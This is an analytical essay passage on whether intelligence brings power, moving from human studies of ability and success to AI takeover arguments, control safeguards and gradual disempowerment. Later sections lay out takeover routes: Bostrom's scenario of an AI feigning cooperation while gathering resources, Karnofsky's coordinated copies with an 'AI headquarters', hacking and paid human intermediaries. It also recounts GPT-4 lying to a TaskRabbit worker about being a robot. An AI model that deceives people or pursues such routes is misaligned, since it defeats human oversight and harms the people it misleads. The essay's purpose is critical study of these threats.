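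Simonton's theory assumes that clever leaders can't simply talk down to their followers, because the slower members would find them condescending and the quicker ones would find them simple-minded. Antonakis and colleagues acknowledge that if a leader could make a message work for everyone, the comprehension problem would disappear and more intelligence would never hurt. The assumption matters a good deal for AI because a chatbot in a million separate conversations doesn't have to choose one level for everyone, as a manager addressing a meeting does.

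### Do the cleverest people get rich?

Income is easy to measure, but it is an imperfect stand-in for power. Money buys influence, yet a government minister can give orders to people who earn twice as much. For the income figure in the table, Strenze used studies that tested people, nearly always before age 25, and recorded their success at least three years later, so a good job couldn't have raised the test score. The correlation of 0.20 means that intelligence is associated with only 4% of the variation in income. Other factors don't predict income much better. Parents' income also correlates with it at 0.20, a person's own level of education at 0.29 and extroversion at 0.10.

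Strenze considers three explanations for why test scores correlate with success. Mental ability may help people do well, a comfortable home may produce both good scores and good jobs, or schools and employers may select people by their test scores. Studies that adjust for parents' education, occupation and income still find an effect of intelligence, along with a separate effect of family background, so the first two explanations both seem partly right.

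A correlation describes the whole population, however, while the objection that clever people don't run the world is about those at the very top. For decades the Swedish army tested the cognitive ability of almost every eighteen-year-old man. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched the scores of 59,000 men to their later wages. Better-paid men generally had higher scores, but above about €60,000 a year the average score levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern. According to Linköping University (2023), the differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament had nothing to do with their cognitive ability.

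The University of Amsterdam (2023) reports that the researchers think luck is probably a large part of the reason, along with the social environment a person is born into. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a simple model, by Denrell and Liu, of how luck could do this. In the model, many people with different levels of skill each make a series of attempts at something, and every success makes the next one more likely. Very skilled people succeed often, but early luck can't improve their results much. Moderately skilled people who start well can do just as well as them. Because there are so many more moderately skilled people, the lucky ones outnumber the very skilled at the top.

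Fortune (2023) quoted the researchers as finding no evidence that people in the very best-paid jobs are "more deserving" than people earning half as much. This holds for cognitive ability, but the researchers had no measure of these men's drive or social skill.

Cognitive ability may not plateau among top earners outside Sweden. In a preliminary draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, the economist Marko Terviö (2023) repeats the analysis with very similar data on Finnish conscripts and finds no plateau. The Finnish and Swedish graphs look almost the same up to about the 90th percentile of earnings, but then the Swedish line goes flat and the Finnish one gets steeper. In the top 1% of Finnish earners, 29% of the men had scores in the highest of the test's nine bands, while in Sweden the share of such men drops steeply above the 97th percentile. Terviö calls the difference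 a mystery. The two countries may separate wages from capital income differently, or some young Swedes who went on to earn a great deal may not have tried very hard on an army test.

Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how clever the top earners are, not how much the cleverest people earn. If luck can multiply some people's incomes many times over, the average ability of top earners can level off even though every extra IQ point still raises a person's expected income. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) asked the second question in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, using four studies that followed nearly 50,000 people in the United States and Britain from youth into adulthood. They found no threshold above which more ability stopped helping and virtually no outcome on which it did harm. This is much more evidence than the study of 171 managers provides, but it covers outcomes such as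 jobs, education and health, which are not the same as having followers.

### Chief executives and politicians

The Swedish army also had a psychologist interview each conscript and score him on traits such as social maturity, persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Economists call the result noncognitive ability. Young men who were outgoing and showed initiative got higher scores, though the score isn't a measure of charisma.

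In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used these records for 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom later ran a company. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, and fewer than a fifth of large-company chief executives were in the top 5%. Noncognitive ability was the best predictor of who became a chief executive, followed by cognitive ability and then height. When they combined the three traits, weighting each by how much it mattered for getting the job, the median large-company chief executive was in the top 5% on the combined measure.

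They conclude that such traits may be necessary for reaching the top but are certainly not sufficient. For every chief executive of a large company, Sweden had more than a hundred men in other management jobs with a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief, and none of them ran a large company during the seven years of the study. The three traits also explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that chiefs of large companies received. Among the chief executives, however, pay and firm size rose with scores in a nearly straight line, with no sign of a plateau.

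Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues suspect many of the smartest employees would rather not have the pressure and uncertainty of a top job. This is a weakness in every study of who ends up on top, because the results reflect both what people are able to get and what they want. Many professors, for instance, would hate to be made head of department.

Dal Bó and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, used the same kind of records and found that Swedish municipal politicians and members of parliament also had higher cognitive and leadership scores, on average, than the people they represented. The advantage remained when the researchers allowed for family background, so coming from a privileged family doesn't fully explain it. Sweden may be unusual because it has strong parties that choose their own candidates. A country where office goes to generals or to the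 sons of presidents might look different.

### Charisma and social skill

The studies so far only observe who has which traits and who gets ahead, but for charisma there are also experiments. *Can Charisma Be Taught?* (Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti, 2011) reports two. In the first, co-workers rated 34 managers before and three months after some of them, chosen at random, received charisma training. In the second, 41 business students gave a speech, took the training and gave the speech again six weeks later. The training taught specific techniques, such as telling stories, drawing contrasts, asking rhetorical questions and using a more animated voice. On average it raised ratings of charisma by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, enough to move a person from the middle of a group to roughly the top quarter.

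Part of charisma, then, is a set of methods that people can write down, and a quick learner should be able to learn some of them. This makes the sharp contrast between cleverness and charm look rather doubtful, even without the argument that charisma also comes from the brain. However, the experiments were small, and higher ratings for a speech are a much smaller effect than a mass movement.

The main evidence on social skill in ordinary jobs is the economist David Deming's *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017). Deming showed that jobs demanding a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of American employment between 1980 and 2012, while jobs that required a lot of mathematics but little social interaction shrank. He also compared two generations of young Americans and found that social skill predicted wages better in the later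 one, and that it was worth more to people who also had high cognitive ability. If that's right, social skill and cognitive ability each make the other more valuable, so it's a mistake to ask which matters more.

Cognitive ability partly overlaps with traits like self-confidence and the desire to lead. The Finnish army tests its conscripts for such traits with a personality questionnaire of 218 yes-or-no questions, and Terviö found a correlation of 0.41 between the results and cognitive scores. A man two standard deviations above average on one test would, on average, be about 0.8 standard deviations above average on the other. Terviö had weighted the parts of both tests to predict earnings as well as possible, which may have made them look more alike than they are. Many men did well on one and badly on the other. The two had almost exactly the same relationship with income.

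### Why the most powerful people are seldom the cleverest

Suppose, for simplicity, that power and cognitive ability both follow a normal curve and have a correlation of 0.3. That figure is realistic, since Jay Zagorsky followed 7,403 Americans for 25 years and found a correlation of 0.30 between intelligence and later income, according to a textbook example published by Macmillan.

People so powerful that only one person in a million has more power are about 4.75 standard deviations above average in power. Multiplying that by the correlation of 0.3 puts their average cognitive ability about 1.4 standard deviations above the population average, at an IQ of about 121. That is the level of a good university student. Their ability would also vary widely, and roughly one in fifteen of them would be below the population average.

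The cleverest people are likewise less exceptional in power than in ability. Someone who is one in a million for ability will on average be 1.4 standard deviations above the mean in power. That puts them ahead of about 92% of the population, at the level of someone with a good job and perhaps a seat on a committee.

Ability still makes a large difference to a person's chance of great power. Someone who is one in a million for ability has about a one in 4,000 chance of being one in a million for power, while an average person's chance is far less than one in a million. The next table shows the same calculation for other correlations.

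| Correlation between power and ability | Average IQ of people at one in a million for power | Share of them below average in ability | Chance that someone at one in a million for ability is also one in a million for power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 107 | 32% | 1 in 115,000 |
| 0.2 | 114 | 17% | 1 in 19,000 |
| 0.3 | 121 | 7% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 136 | 0.3% | 1 in 330 |

Even if the correlation between intelligence and success were 0.5, which is higher than most of the correlations Strenze collected, almost none of the cleverest people would reach the very top. Other things matter too, such as family, luck, ambition and charm, and reaching the very top takes an extraordinary amount of some of them. People of fairly good ability who might have that far outnumber geniuses.

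The Swedish chief executives allow a rough check. Adams and colleagues report that the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 0.1% for income, which starts 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. If ability and income correlate at 0.3, the expected ability of someone at that point is 0.93 standard deviations above average, or roughly the top 18%. The median chief executive was actually in the top 17% for ability. Such a crude model shouldn't be expected to match this closely, since real incomes don't follow a normal curve and these men didn't get their jobs by earning a lot. But it does show that if ability helps to a moderate degree, we should expect chief executives to be only fairly clever.

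Even if intelligence brought a great deal of power, the people at the top would mostly not be the cleverest. So the fact that clever people don't run the world is poor evidence that intelligence doesn't bring power.

### From people to machines

A second reason not to read too much into modest correlations is that a correlation depends on how much the people in the sample differ. Statisticians call this problem restriction of range, and Judge and colleagues adjusted their figure from 0.21 to 0.27 to correct for it.

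Suppose that ability and success have a correlation of 0.6 in the whole population. Then 36% of the variation in success goes with ability, and the other 64% comes from everything else. Suppose also that people in one profession differ in ability half as much as the general population. Halving the spread cuts the variation due to ability to a quarter, from 36 to 9. Everything else varies as much as before and still contributes 64. Within the profession, ability therefore accounts for 9 parts out of 73, or about 12%, and the correlation is the square root of that, about 0.35. An extra point of ability still adds as much to success as before, but people in the profession differ by fewer points, so luck and connections account for a larger share of the differences in their success.

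Strenze left out studies of a single employer or occupation to avoid a restricted range of intelligence. But for the question about AI, even a perfect sample of the human race has a restricted range. On the scale that matters to Yudkowsky, which runs from mice to humans and beyond, people are bunched together. They have nearly the same brain and roughly the same number of hours in a day.

A biologist who tested a thousand mice on mazes might find that the clever ones get slightly more cheese, with a correlation of 0.2, and that most of the remaining variation comes from body size and nest location. The result would be sound, but it wouldn't suggest that a much cleverer mammal might keep cows and build a cheese factory, because the mice differed only in how well they did the things that mice do. If a superintelligence could likewise do kinds of things that people can't, Strenze's correlations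 wouldn't reveal it.

The human studies can't show whether a superintelligent AI would be weak or strong, because they mostly cover people with IQs between 70 and 150, and nobody has tested anyone far beyond that range. Extrapolating from them gives conflicting results. If the straight line from the worked example continued, a machine 20 standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would be six standard deviations above average in power, a level that only about eight people alive would reach. But Antonakis and colleagues found a curve in which ratings fall once a manager's IQ goes above 120, and if that curve continued, the same machine would be rated lower than any human manager.

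## Does power come from authority and trust, and could an AI be given them?

Much of a person's power may depend on other people, though studies of test scores treat it as a personal trait. Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate. His example is Donald Trump, who can give orders because hundreds of millions of people accept the US government as legitimate and the presidency puts him at the head of it. The day after Trump left office in January 2021, he was as intelligent as before but could no longer order an air strike.

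Patel thinks strategy games have misled people about power. Games like Go and Diplomacy reward pure strategic reasoning because their designers built them to. Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War, makes players negotiate with one another, but each player's armies always try to carry out their written orders. A real ruler has to get soldiers to obey, which is a large part of politics.

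Patel also doubts that today's AI systems are learning how to get power. Companies make them smarter by training them on specific, valuable tasks such as coding, which has little to do with running a country. He does accept that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. However, developers also train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, which is closer to winning trust than coding is.

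In the Swedish army records, cognitive ability predicted who became a chief executive better than height did. At least for chief executives, the records are evidence against Patel's suspicion that extreme power may be even less closely related to abstract reasoning than to height. Patel also remarks that physicists don't run the world, but geniuses are so rare that this would be true even if ability helped a great deal.

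Intelligence can also help a person gain authority. In 1922 Stalin took a party post that his rivals considered dull, and he used its control over appointments to fill the party with people who owed him their jobs. The authority he ruled with came partly from his skill at this kind of manoeuvring, along with luck and ruthlessness. That skill is part of intelligence in the broad sense, even if no test measures it.

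*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an essay from the LessWrong community, offers a useful way to connect intelligence with authority. A rich person has what the essay calls "keyholder" power, because banks and companies respond to that person's passwords, signatures and identity documents. Intelligence is then partly the ability to get through locks without the key, as a hacker does. The essay argues that a sufficiently superior mind could gain power this way very suddenly, but doubts that any individual has made so drastic a leap since humans invented such locks. Pizarro comes fairly close, since he was soon giving orders to an empire through its captive emperor, but he also had soldiers and guns.

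The gorilla comparison looks weaker because human ancestors didn't have to get past passwords, property law or a chain of command. None of these existed until humans created them.

### Individuals and groups

Patel mainly contrasts what intelligence does for a person with what it does for a society. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and Patel thinks this helped it gain a global empire.

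He draws his evidence from the economist Garett Jones, who argues that test scores predict a person's income only modestly, while a nation's average score correlates strongly with how well the nation does. Jones attributes this to the spillover effects of intelligence, since people in smarter societies cooperate and save more.

Researchers dispute the national scores. The best-known collection, started by the psychologist Richard Lynn, relies on small or unrepresentative samples for many poor countries and fills some gaps with guesses based on neighbouring countries. Wealth also pays for schooling and good nutrition, which raise test scores, so the correlation probably exists partly because wealth raises scores. Patel's contrast doesn't depend on these scores. Tasmania is better evidence for it, if Henrich is right that people there had fewer tools because they had fewer people to learn from.

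An AI system might already count as a group. A commenter on Patel's essay argues that thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue a shared goal in ways that people would find hard to prevent or even notice. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Patel has suggested that Google could one day make a million copies of the AI equivalents of its star engineers, and that future firms could coordinate far better than today's.

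Having many copies doesn't give an AI system authority. Steam engines made Britain more powerful, but ministers, admirals and company directors decided how to use that power, not steam engineers such as Richard Trevithick. A million copies of an AI could write software together without anyone's permission, but they couldn't make a bank release money or a regiment march just by agreeing among themselves. They would need somebody outside the group to accept their instructions, or a way to bypass that person.

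### Getting people to do what you want

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus argues that people who imagine AI takeovers greatly underestimate how hard one would be. He cites the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used the word "friction" for everything that goes wrong between a plan and its result. Elkus says the worst source of friction is other people.

His main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it with a small circle and depended on spies to report who would fight and who would collaborate. He had plenty of authority, but it made his information worse because nobody could safely contradict him. Informants, spies and senior officers each told their superiors the story they thought Putin wanted.

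Elkus also describes Uber and Lyft drivers who worked together to trick the companies' pricing software into raising fares. People could do the same to an AI that tried to manage them, perhaps with AI tools of their own. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American public health authorities had vast expertise and data but couldn't get the public to wear masks reliably.

These are good reasons to distrust any scenario in which every human does what the machine needs. Elkus admits that they don't refute the danger, and some of the examples apply better than others. A mask campaign needs nearly everyone to comply, whereas Cortés needed only the Tlaxcalans and others who already wanted the Aztecs gone. Putin's case shows that a ruler with bad information fails, not that an intelligent planner does. A system that could compare thousands of reports might notice that they were too optimistic, but it might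 equally have only optimistic reports to compare.

### Keeping capability and power apart

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment and say that power, rather than intelligence, matters for AI's effects. As Second Thoughts summarises one of their arguments, modern humans control their surroundings far better than distant ancestors who were almost genetically identical to them. Henrich makes a similar argument.

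*Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a diagram in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare two views of how people might lose control of AI. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system will automatically be more powerful, so they focus on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can limit how much power a capable system gets. For instance, a company could give a very capable system read-only access to the company's accounts and require a person to approve every payment, without making the system any less intelligent.

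Their proposed safeguards include monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it goes outside set limits, and simpler, more trusted AI systems that supervise the complicated ones. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly advises developers to limit a system's "affordances", meaning its resources and opportunities for affecting the world, to what its task strictly requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers ways to restrict how far AI agents can act directly on the world, after early incidents in which agents took harmful, irreversible actions.

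In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems". An AI can't remove such limits just by improving its own design, any more than a clerk can gain the right to sign cheques by getting better at arithmetic. But saying that the limits are external is different from saying that they should be. If they exist only because people choose to maintain them, we need to know whether people will keep doing so.

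In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at cautious ones, such as hospitals choosing software to predict sepsis. In one study the group cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without institutional approval. The group also thinks ordinary safeguards will work on systems of roughly human ability but fail against much more capable ones. It compares a superintelligence to a hostile intelligence agency, against which a good password is little help.

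Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep control of their AI systems because costly mistakes are bad for business. That seems right for unreliable systems. But the owners of a reliable system would no longer have this commercial reason to check its work, and they might give it more authority because it had behaved so well.

### How people could lose power without a takeover

If power rests on other people's consent, an AI could gain it without seizing it, because people could hand it over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this might happen to a whole society even if no AI system ever tried to gain power.

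Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies and governments need people. About 60% of US GDP goes to paying for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. People earn money because their work is useful, and firms then make what those people want to buy. They argue that this dependence is much of the reason institutions serve our interests, and that we overlook it because we have never seen it absent.

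First, AI labour becomes cheaper than human labour. A program is easy to copy, can work all night, and requires no minimum wage or social security contributions. Firms and workers who expect this also invest less in human skills, so they have fewer of those skills to rely on later.

Competition can push firms to delegate decisions as well as tasks to AI, even if nobody at those firms thinks AI should be in charge. Suppose two retailers use AI systems that are better than their managers at choosing suppliers. One retailer's managers check every choice, while the other's let the system place orders immediately. If the second retailer's prices are lower as a result, the first has to stop checking or lose customers.

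Finally, institutions need people's consent less. A strike has little force if the employer can run the business without the strikers. Governments have historically depended on citizens for taxes, soldiers and compliance with the law, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence helped bring about mass education and wider political rights. A government that got most of its revenue by taxing AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. People could still vote, but the companies that profited from automation would have more and more money to influence politicians and public opinion.

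People might not notice their loss of power for a long time. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Oil-rich states are a rough precedent for part of this. Political scientists have long argued that rulers who can live on oil revenue have less need to bargain with taxpayers. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive the loss of this pressure. If AI also replaced workers and soldiers, those institutions would have to survive the loss of several other pressures at the same time.

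The argument depends on AI becoming able to replace people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted technological progress. If people stayed better than machines at some essential jobs, they would keep some leverage, though it might belong to the workers in those jobs, such as electricians, rather than to voters in general.

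It is also unclear who would end up with the power that most people lost. It could go to the people who own the AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this is a risk but think that much of the power could effectively pass to the systems, because AI labour would be too fast and complicated for anyone to oversee closely. Owners would have trouble using a system to get what they want if they couldn't tell what it was doing.

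### Work that AI already does

Some of this delegation has already happened. The AI Futures Project cited Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that AI wrote 30% of the company's code in 2025. In a survey by the website Stack Overflow, 62% of programmers said they used AI to help them code, and the company behind Cursor, a popular coding tool, claimed that its users generated almost a billion lines a day. The group expected all these numbers to rise.

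But people can let AI write code without giving up control, just as an architect can let others lay the bricks. Advising people on what to decide comes closer to having authority. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also cites 2025 news reports that AI had plausibly worked out Trump's tariffs on different countries, because four of the most popular AI models recommended the same method when asked how to calculate a tariff policy. The government denied this but wouldn't say who had done the calculation. If an official did copy a chatbot's answer, the chatbot shaped trade policy without holding office, though the official could have ignored it.

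Programmers and officials may use AI more than most people. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. These figures are old, but they still illustrate a useful distinction, since many people can use a tool without any institution depending on it.

Being given work can give an AI limited power, even if people can take the work back. A prime minister is powerful although parliament could remove them, because most of the time it doesn't. But full power includes getting one's way against opposition, and a delegate who must stop as soon as somebody objects can't do that. So long as Microsoft's engineers can reject an AI system's code and do without it, the system influences the company's software but doesn't control it.

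Two things could make the difference smaller. First, people may lose the ability to judge when to object. An engineer who has to approve ten times as much code as before can't read it all with the same care. The engineer still has the formal right to refuse, but that right is less useful to someone who can't tell what to refuse. Second, taking the work back may cost too much, which is also an obstacle to switching a system off.

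Delegates have occasionally replaced the rulers they served. The Merovingian kings of the Franks let officials called mayors of the palace run the kingdom for them, and in 751 one of these mayors, Pepin, deposed the king and took the throne. Although his family had governed for generations by then, he still needed the nobles to accept him as king, and he also sought the pope's approval.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a future of "CEOs on paper" who let AI make all the decisions because their competitors do the same. In the same piece, Narayanan says we are definitely heading for that world, but he isn't sure it is a safety risk. He compares AI to the internet, which no company can do without today. He expects the change to take decades, with people's jobs shifting toward whatever AI can't yet do.

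The comparison with the internet seems weak. A company whose chief executive always defers to an AI no longer decides for itself what to sell, as a company that depends on the internet still does. *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint, that such a world would hardly be "normal". Narayanan says he would change his mind if AI companies were rapidly coming to defer to their systems across very broad areas, with AI leading teams, handling procurement and moving large sums of money. He would take that as really strong evidence that the rest of the world could feel AI's effects suddenly.

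Giving an AI authority and trust may matter even if it is not superintelligent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that specialised abilities, wide deployment and influence over important decisions can make an AI a serious risk even if it is not smarter than humans overall. A system that was only adequate at approving loans would have a lot of influence if every bank used it.

### Automated firms

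Patel is closer to this picture than to the view that AI will stay weak. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and he thinks this is more likely than a single AI outthinking everyone. He is disputing how AI could come to control events, which leaves much of the risk in place. If the firms that hand the most decisions to AI win, competition would favor the kind of delegation that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

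Competition might also limit what any one system could gain. In the conversation with Cotra, Narayanan points out that a company needs an edge over its competitors to succeed, and a system that everybody can buy doesn't give anybody an edge. This is a good objection to the idea that one AI would quickly outgrow all its rivals. But competition protects people less, because they could lose influence in every firm at once without any firm pulling ahead.

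Patel's route would at least be easier to see than a secret plot. An automated firm has a bank account, a tax bill and directors whom a court can summon, so a government would have ordinary legal ways to intervene, but it would need to use them before it came to depend on the firm's taxes and services.

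## How could a system without a body act on the world?

Even a fully automated company can rent a warehouse or sue a supplier because the law gives companies those rights. A program doesn't have them, and it can directly do nothing but send data to other machines. Anyone who thinks an AI system could take control of events has to explain how it could use text and code to move goods, construct buildings or make people obey. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, remarks that people new to the debate tend to focus on computers' lack of arms and legs.

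A system without a body could act on the world by sending messages, if people and machines responded to some of them. Many people already work mostly this way. A fund manager in London can close a factory in Ohio using only a keyboard, because other people and machines respond to her messages.

### From text to physical events

Money is the most general way for such a system to act on the world. It could earn money by writing software, trading or selling advice, then spend it on server time or on somebody's labour. Holding money may be harder than earning it, since banks require an account's owner to be a person or a company. But a cryptocurrency wallet needs only a secret key, which a program can store as easily as a person can.

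An AI system could pay people to do what software can't, such as collecting a parcel or repairing a pump. Some would know an AI system was instructing them, while others might think they worked for a person. Many remote workers have never met the manager who emails them, so a system that wrote like a manager might not seem odd to them.

An AI without money or staff could still influence the world by giving advice. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* imagines an AI company that lets an AI adviser decide how to allocate its resources. The adviser steadily supplies improvements, and the company keeps it secret to protect its lead. At least at first, the company is free to ignore the advice, as was the official who may have copied a chatbot's tariff formula.

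A system could also design things that people build. If a company likes an AI system's design for a chip or a warehouse, the company itself will pay to build it. Its engineers will test whether the product does what they asked for, but they may not find out everything else it does.

Finally, a system could break into other computers, including those that control machinery. Stuxnet, the malicious program in the post's title, damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran while showing technicians false readings.

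### Bostrom's six superpowers

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom groups the abilities that would make these routes dangerous into six "cognitive superpowers". He counts a system as having a superpower only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds that of the rest of global civilisation combined. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarises the six in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes.

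| Superpower | What the system could do | Whom it would have to outdo together |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Design better AI systems, including better versions of itself | All other AI researchers |
| Strategy | Make long-term plans that succeed against clever opponents | All governments, armies and firms |
| Social manipulation | Persuade people and steer organisations | All politicians, advertisers and negotiators |
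| Hacking | Find and use weaknesses in computer systems | All other attackers and defenders |
| Technology research | Invent new technologies, including weapons | All other scientists and engineers |
| Economic productivity | Generate wealth | The rest of the world economy |

Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI" that needs their help to improve. In the second, the AI becomes better at AI design than they are and improves itself, much as I. J. Good imagined in 1965. By the end of this phase it has all six superpowers. In the third, it prepares in secret, behaving cooperatively while it makes plans and gathers resources, perhaps after persuading its keepers to give it internet access. In the fourth, it is strong enough to act openly.

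A system with all six superpowers would win almost by definition, since governments and armies presumably couldn't stop something that can out-plan all of them combined. So the scenario depends mostly on the second phase, and on one system pulling that far ahead of everyone else, including people with other AI systems. A company whose model was two months ahead of its competitors' would have to outdo those models as well as the people using them.

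Intelligence amplification and hacking look the most attainable, because nearly all the work happens on computers and a system can often find out quickly whether an idea works. But AI research needs a lot of chips, and other people own most of them. Technology research usually has to wait for physical experiments. Economic productivity looks the least attainable early on, because the system would have to produce more than everyone else in a world that produces over $100 trillion of goods and services a year.

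Strategy and social manipulation are harder to judge because different people's skills can't simply be added together. A thousand good negotiators aren't equivalent to one who is a thousand times as good, so it isn't clear what exceeding their combined ability would mean.

The conquistadors Kokotajlo describes never met a standard like Bostrom's for having a superpower, and an AI system might not need to either. A system with a great deal of money and the social skills of a competent diplomat might gain considerable influence without meeting that standard.

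### Human-level ability in very large numbers

Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity even if none of them were smarter than a capable person. He asks readers to assume that AI systems can do whatever a person working remotely can do and for some reason coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he considers only whether they would win. He thinks they could, mainly because there might be so many of them.

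Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so the hardware that trained one could afterwards run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky takes his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need. He assumes that training takes 10^30 basic arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

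The computing power used for training would therefore be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That number equals about 6% of the world's working-age population and is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. If the training took only three months, the same machines could run nearly 1.3 billion copies at once.

The inputs are very uncertain. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, and using her figure would cut the result to 30 million copies. He replies that using all of her central estimates would raise the total, because training would also take more computing power. Under those estimates, such AI would also arrive later than around 2036, the date he assumes.

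The same calculation works for existing models whose developers publish the figures, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter. The table assumes that each copy writes 50 tokens a second without stopping.

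| | Karnofsky's assumed system | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to train it | 10^30 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Operations per second to run one copy | 10^14 | 4 × 10^13 |
| Copies the training computation could run for a year | About 300 million | About 30,000 |

Karnofsky's guess about the computation needed to run each copy was fairly accurate. The gap comes from training, where his system used about 26,000 times as many operations as Llama. Llama is now an old model, and a training run of 10^27 operations would be enough to run about 300,000 copies at the rate he guessed, which is as many workers as a very large company has. The true number would probably be lower, because chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training. But a big AI company has much more hardware than it uses for one training run, and 50 tokens a second is far faster than anybody types.

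The computing power used for a single training run today could therefore run far fewer than hundreds of millions of copies. But Karnofsky expects the number to grow after the first system arrives. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. He thinks this could quickly produce a population of billions.

His argument puts all of those copies on the same side. He considers the objection that AI systems belonging to different companies and governments would keep one another in check, and answers that they wouldn't if they were willing to coordinate against people. That's true, but he assumes they would coordinate. A million accountants at competing firms have far more combined skill than any one firm, but nobody worries about them acting together.

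Karnofsky also accepts that people could try to shut down the servers, so the copies would need an "AI headquarters", his term for property where they could run safely. He suggests that human allies might rent the buildings and servers, which would then officially belong to people. This plan therefore relies on human intermediaries, even with hundreds of millions of copies.

### Satoshi Nakamoto and the TaskRabbit worker

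Bitcoin's creator led strangers to fill warehouses with machines that run its network, while communicating only through text. In October 2008, somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto sent a cryptography mailing list a nine-page design for the digital currency. Nakamoto released the software the following January, worked with volunteers through emails and forum posts, and disappeared in 2011. Nobody has established who Nakamoto was, or whether the name belonged to one person. By common estimates, Nakamoto holds about a million bitcoins, which at times have been worth more than $100 billion.

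Nakamoto's case shows that an author can start a worldwide industry without appearing in person. It is weaker evidence about control. Volunteers could read Nakamoto's code, so they didn't have to trust its author, and many joined because they hoped to profit. Nakamoto has also spent almost none of the resulting fortune. And many other people have presumably posted clever designs under false names without success.

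The best-known case of an AI system acting through a person dates from 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI's safety report mentioned that the model had got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. *The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals, which ran the test, gives the full sequence and shows how much help the model had.

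The researchers told GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. The model couldn't use a web browser, so a researcher clicked and typed for it, interpreting unclear commands generously. GPT-4 wrote a job description offering $20, and a worker opened the account.

Logging in brought up another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 planned to give it to a second copy of itself, which couldn't have seen the image either. A researcher deleted this plan and wrote instead that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then asked the worker for help and sent a screenshot. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned in writing, without prompting from the researcher, that it should hide the truth and make up an excuse. The worker solved the puzzle and got a five-star review and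 a 10% tip, but by then the CAPTCHA had timed out, and the researcher ended the test.

The humans chose the goal, provided the money and got the model past the step where it was stuck, while GPT-4 handled the conversation. ARC Evals says it gave this kind of help deliberately, to explore abilities slightly beyond what models could then do, and later stopped helping agents that got stuck. The case is good evidence that a worker will help a stranger who asks politely and pays, but much weaker evidence about whether GPT-4 could have thought of hiring someone.

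### AI systems that hire people

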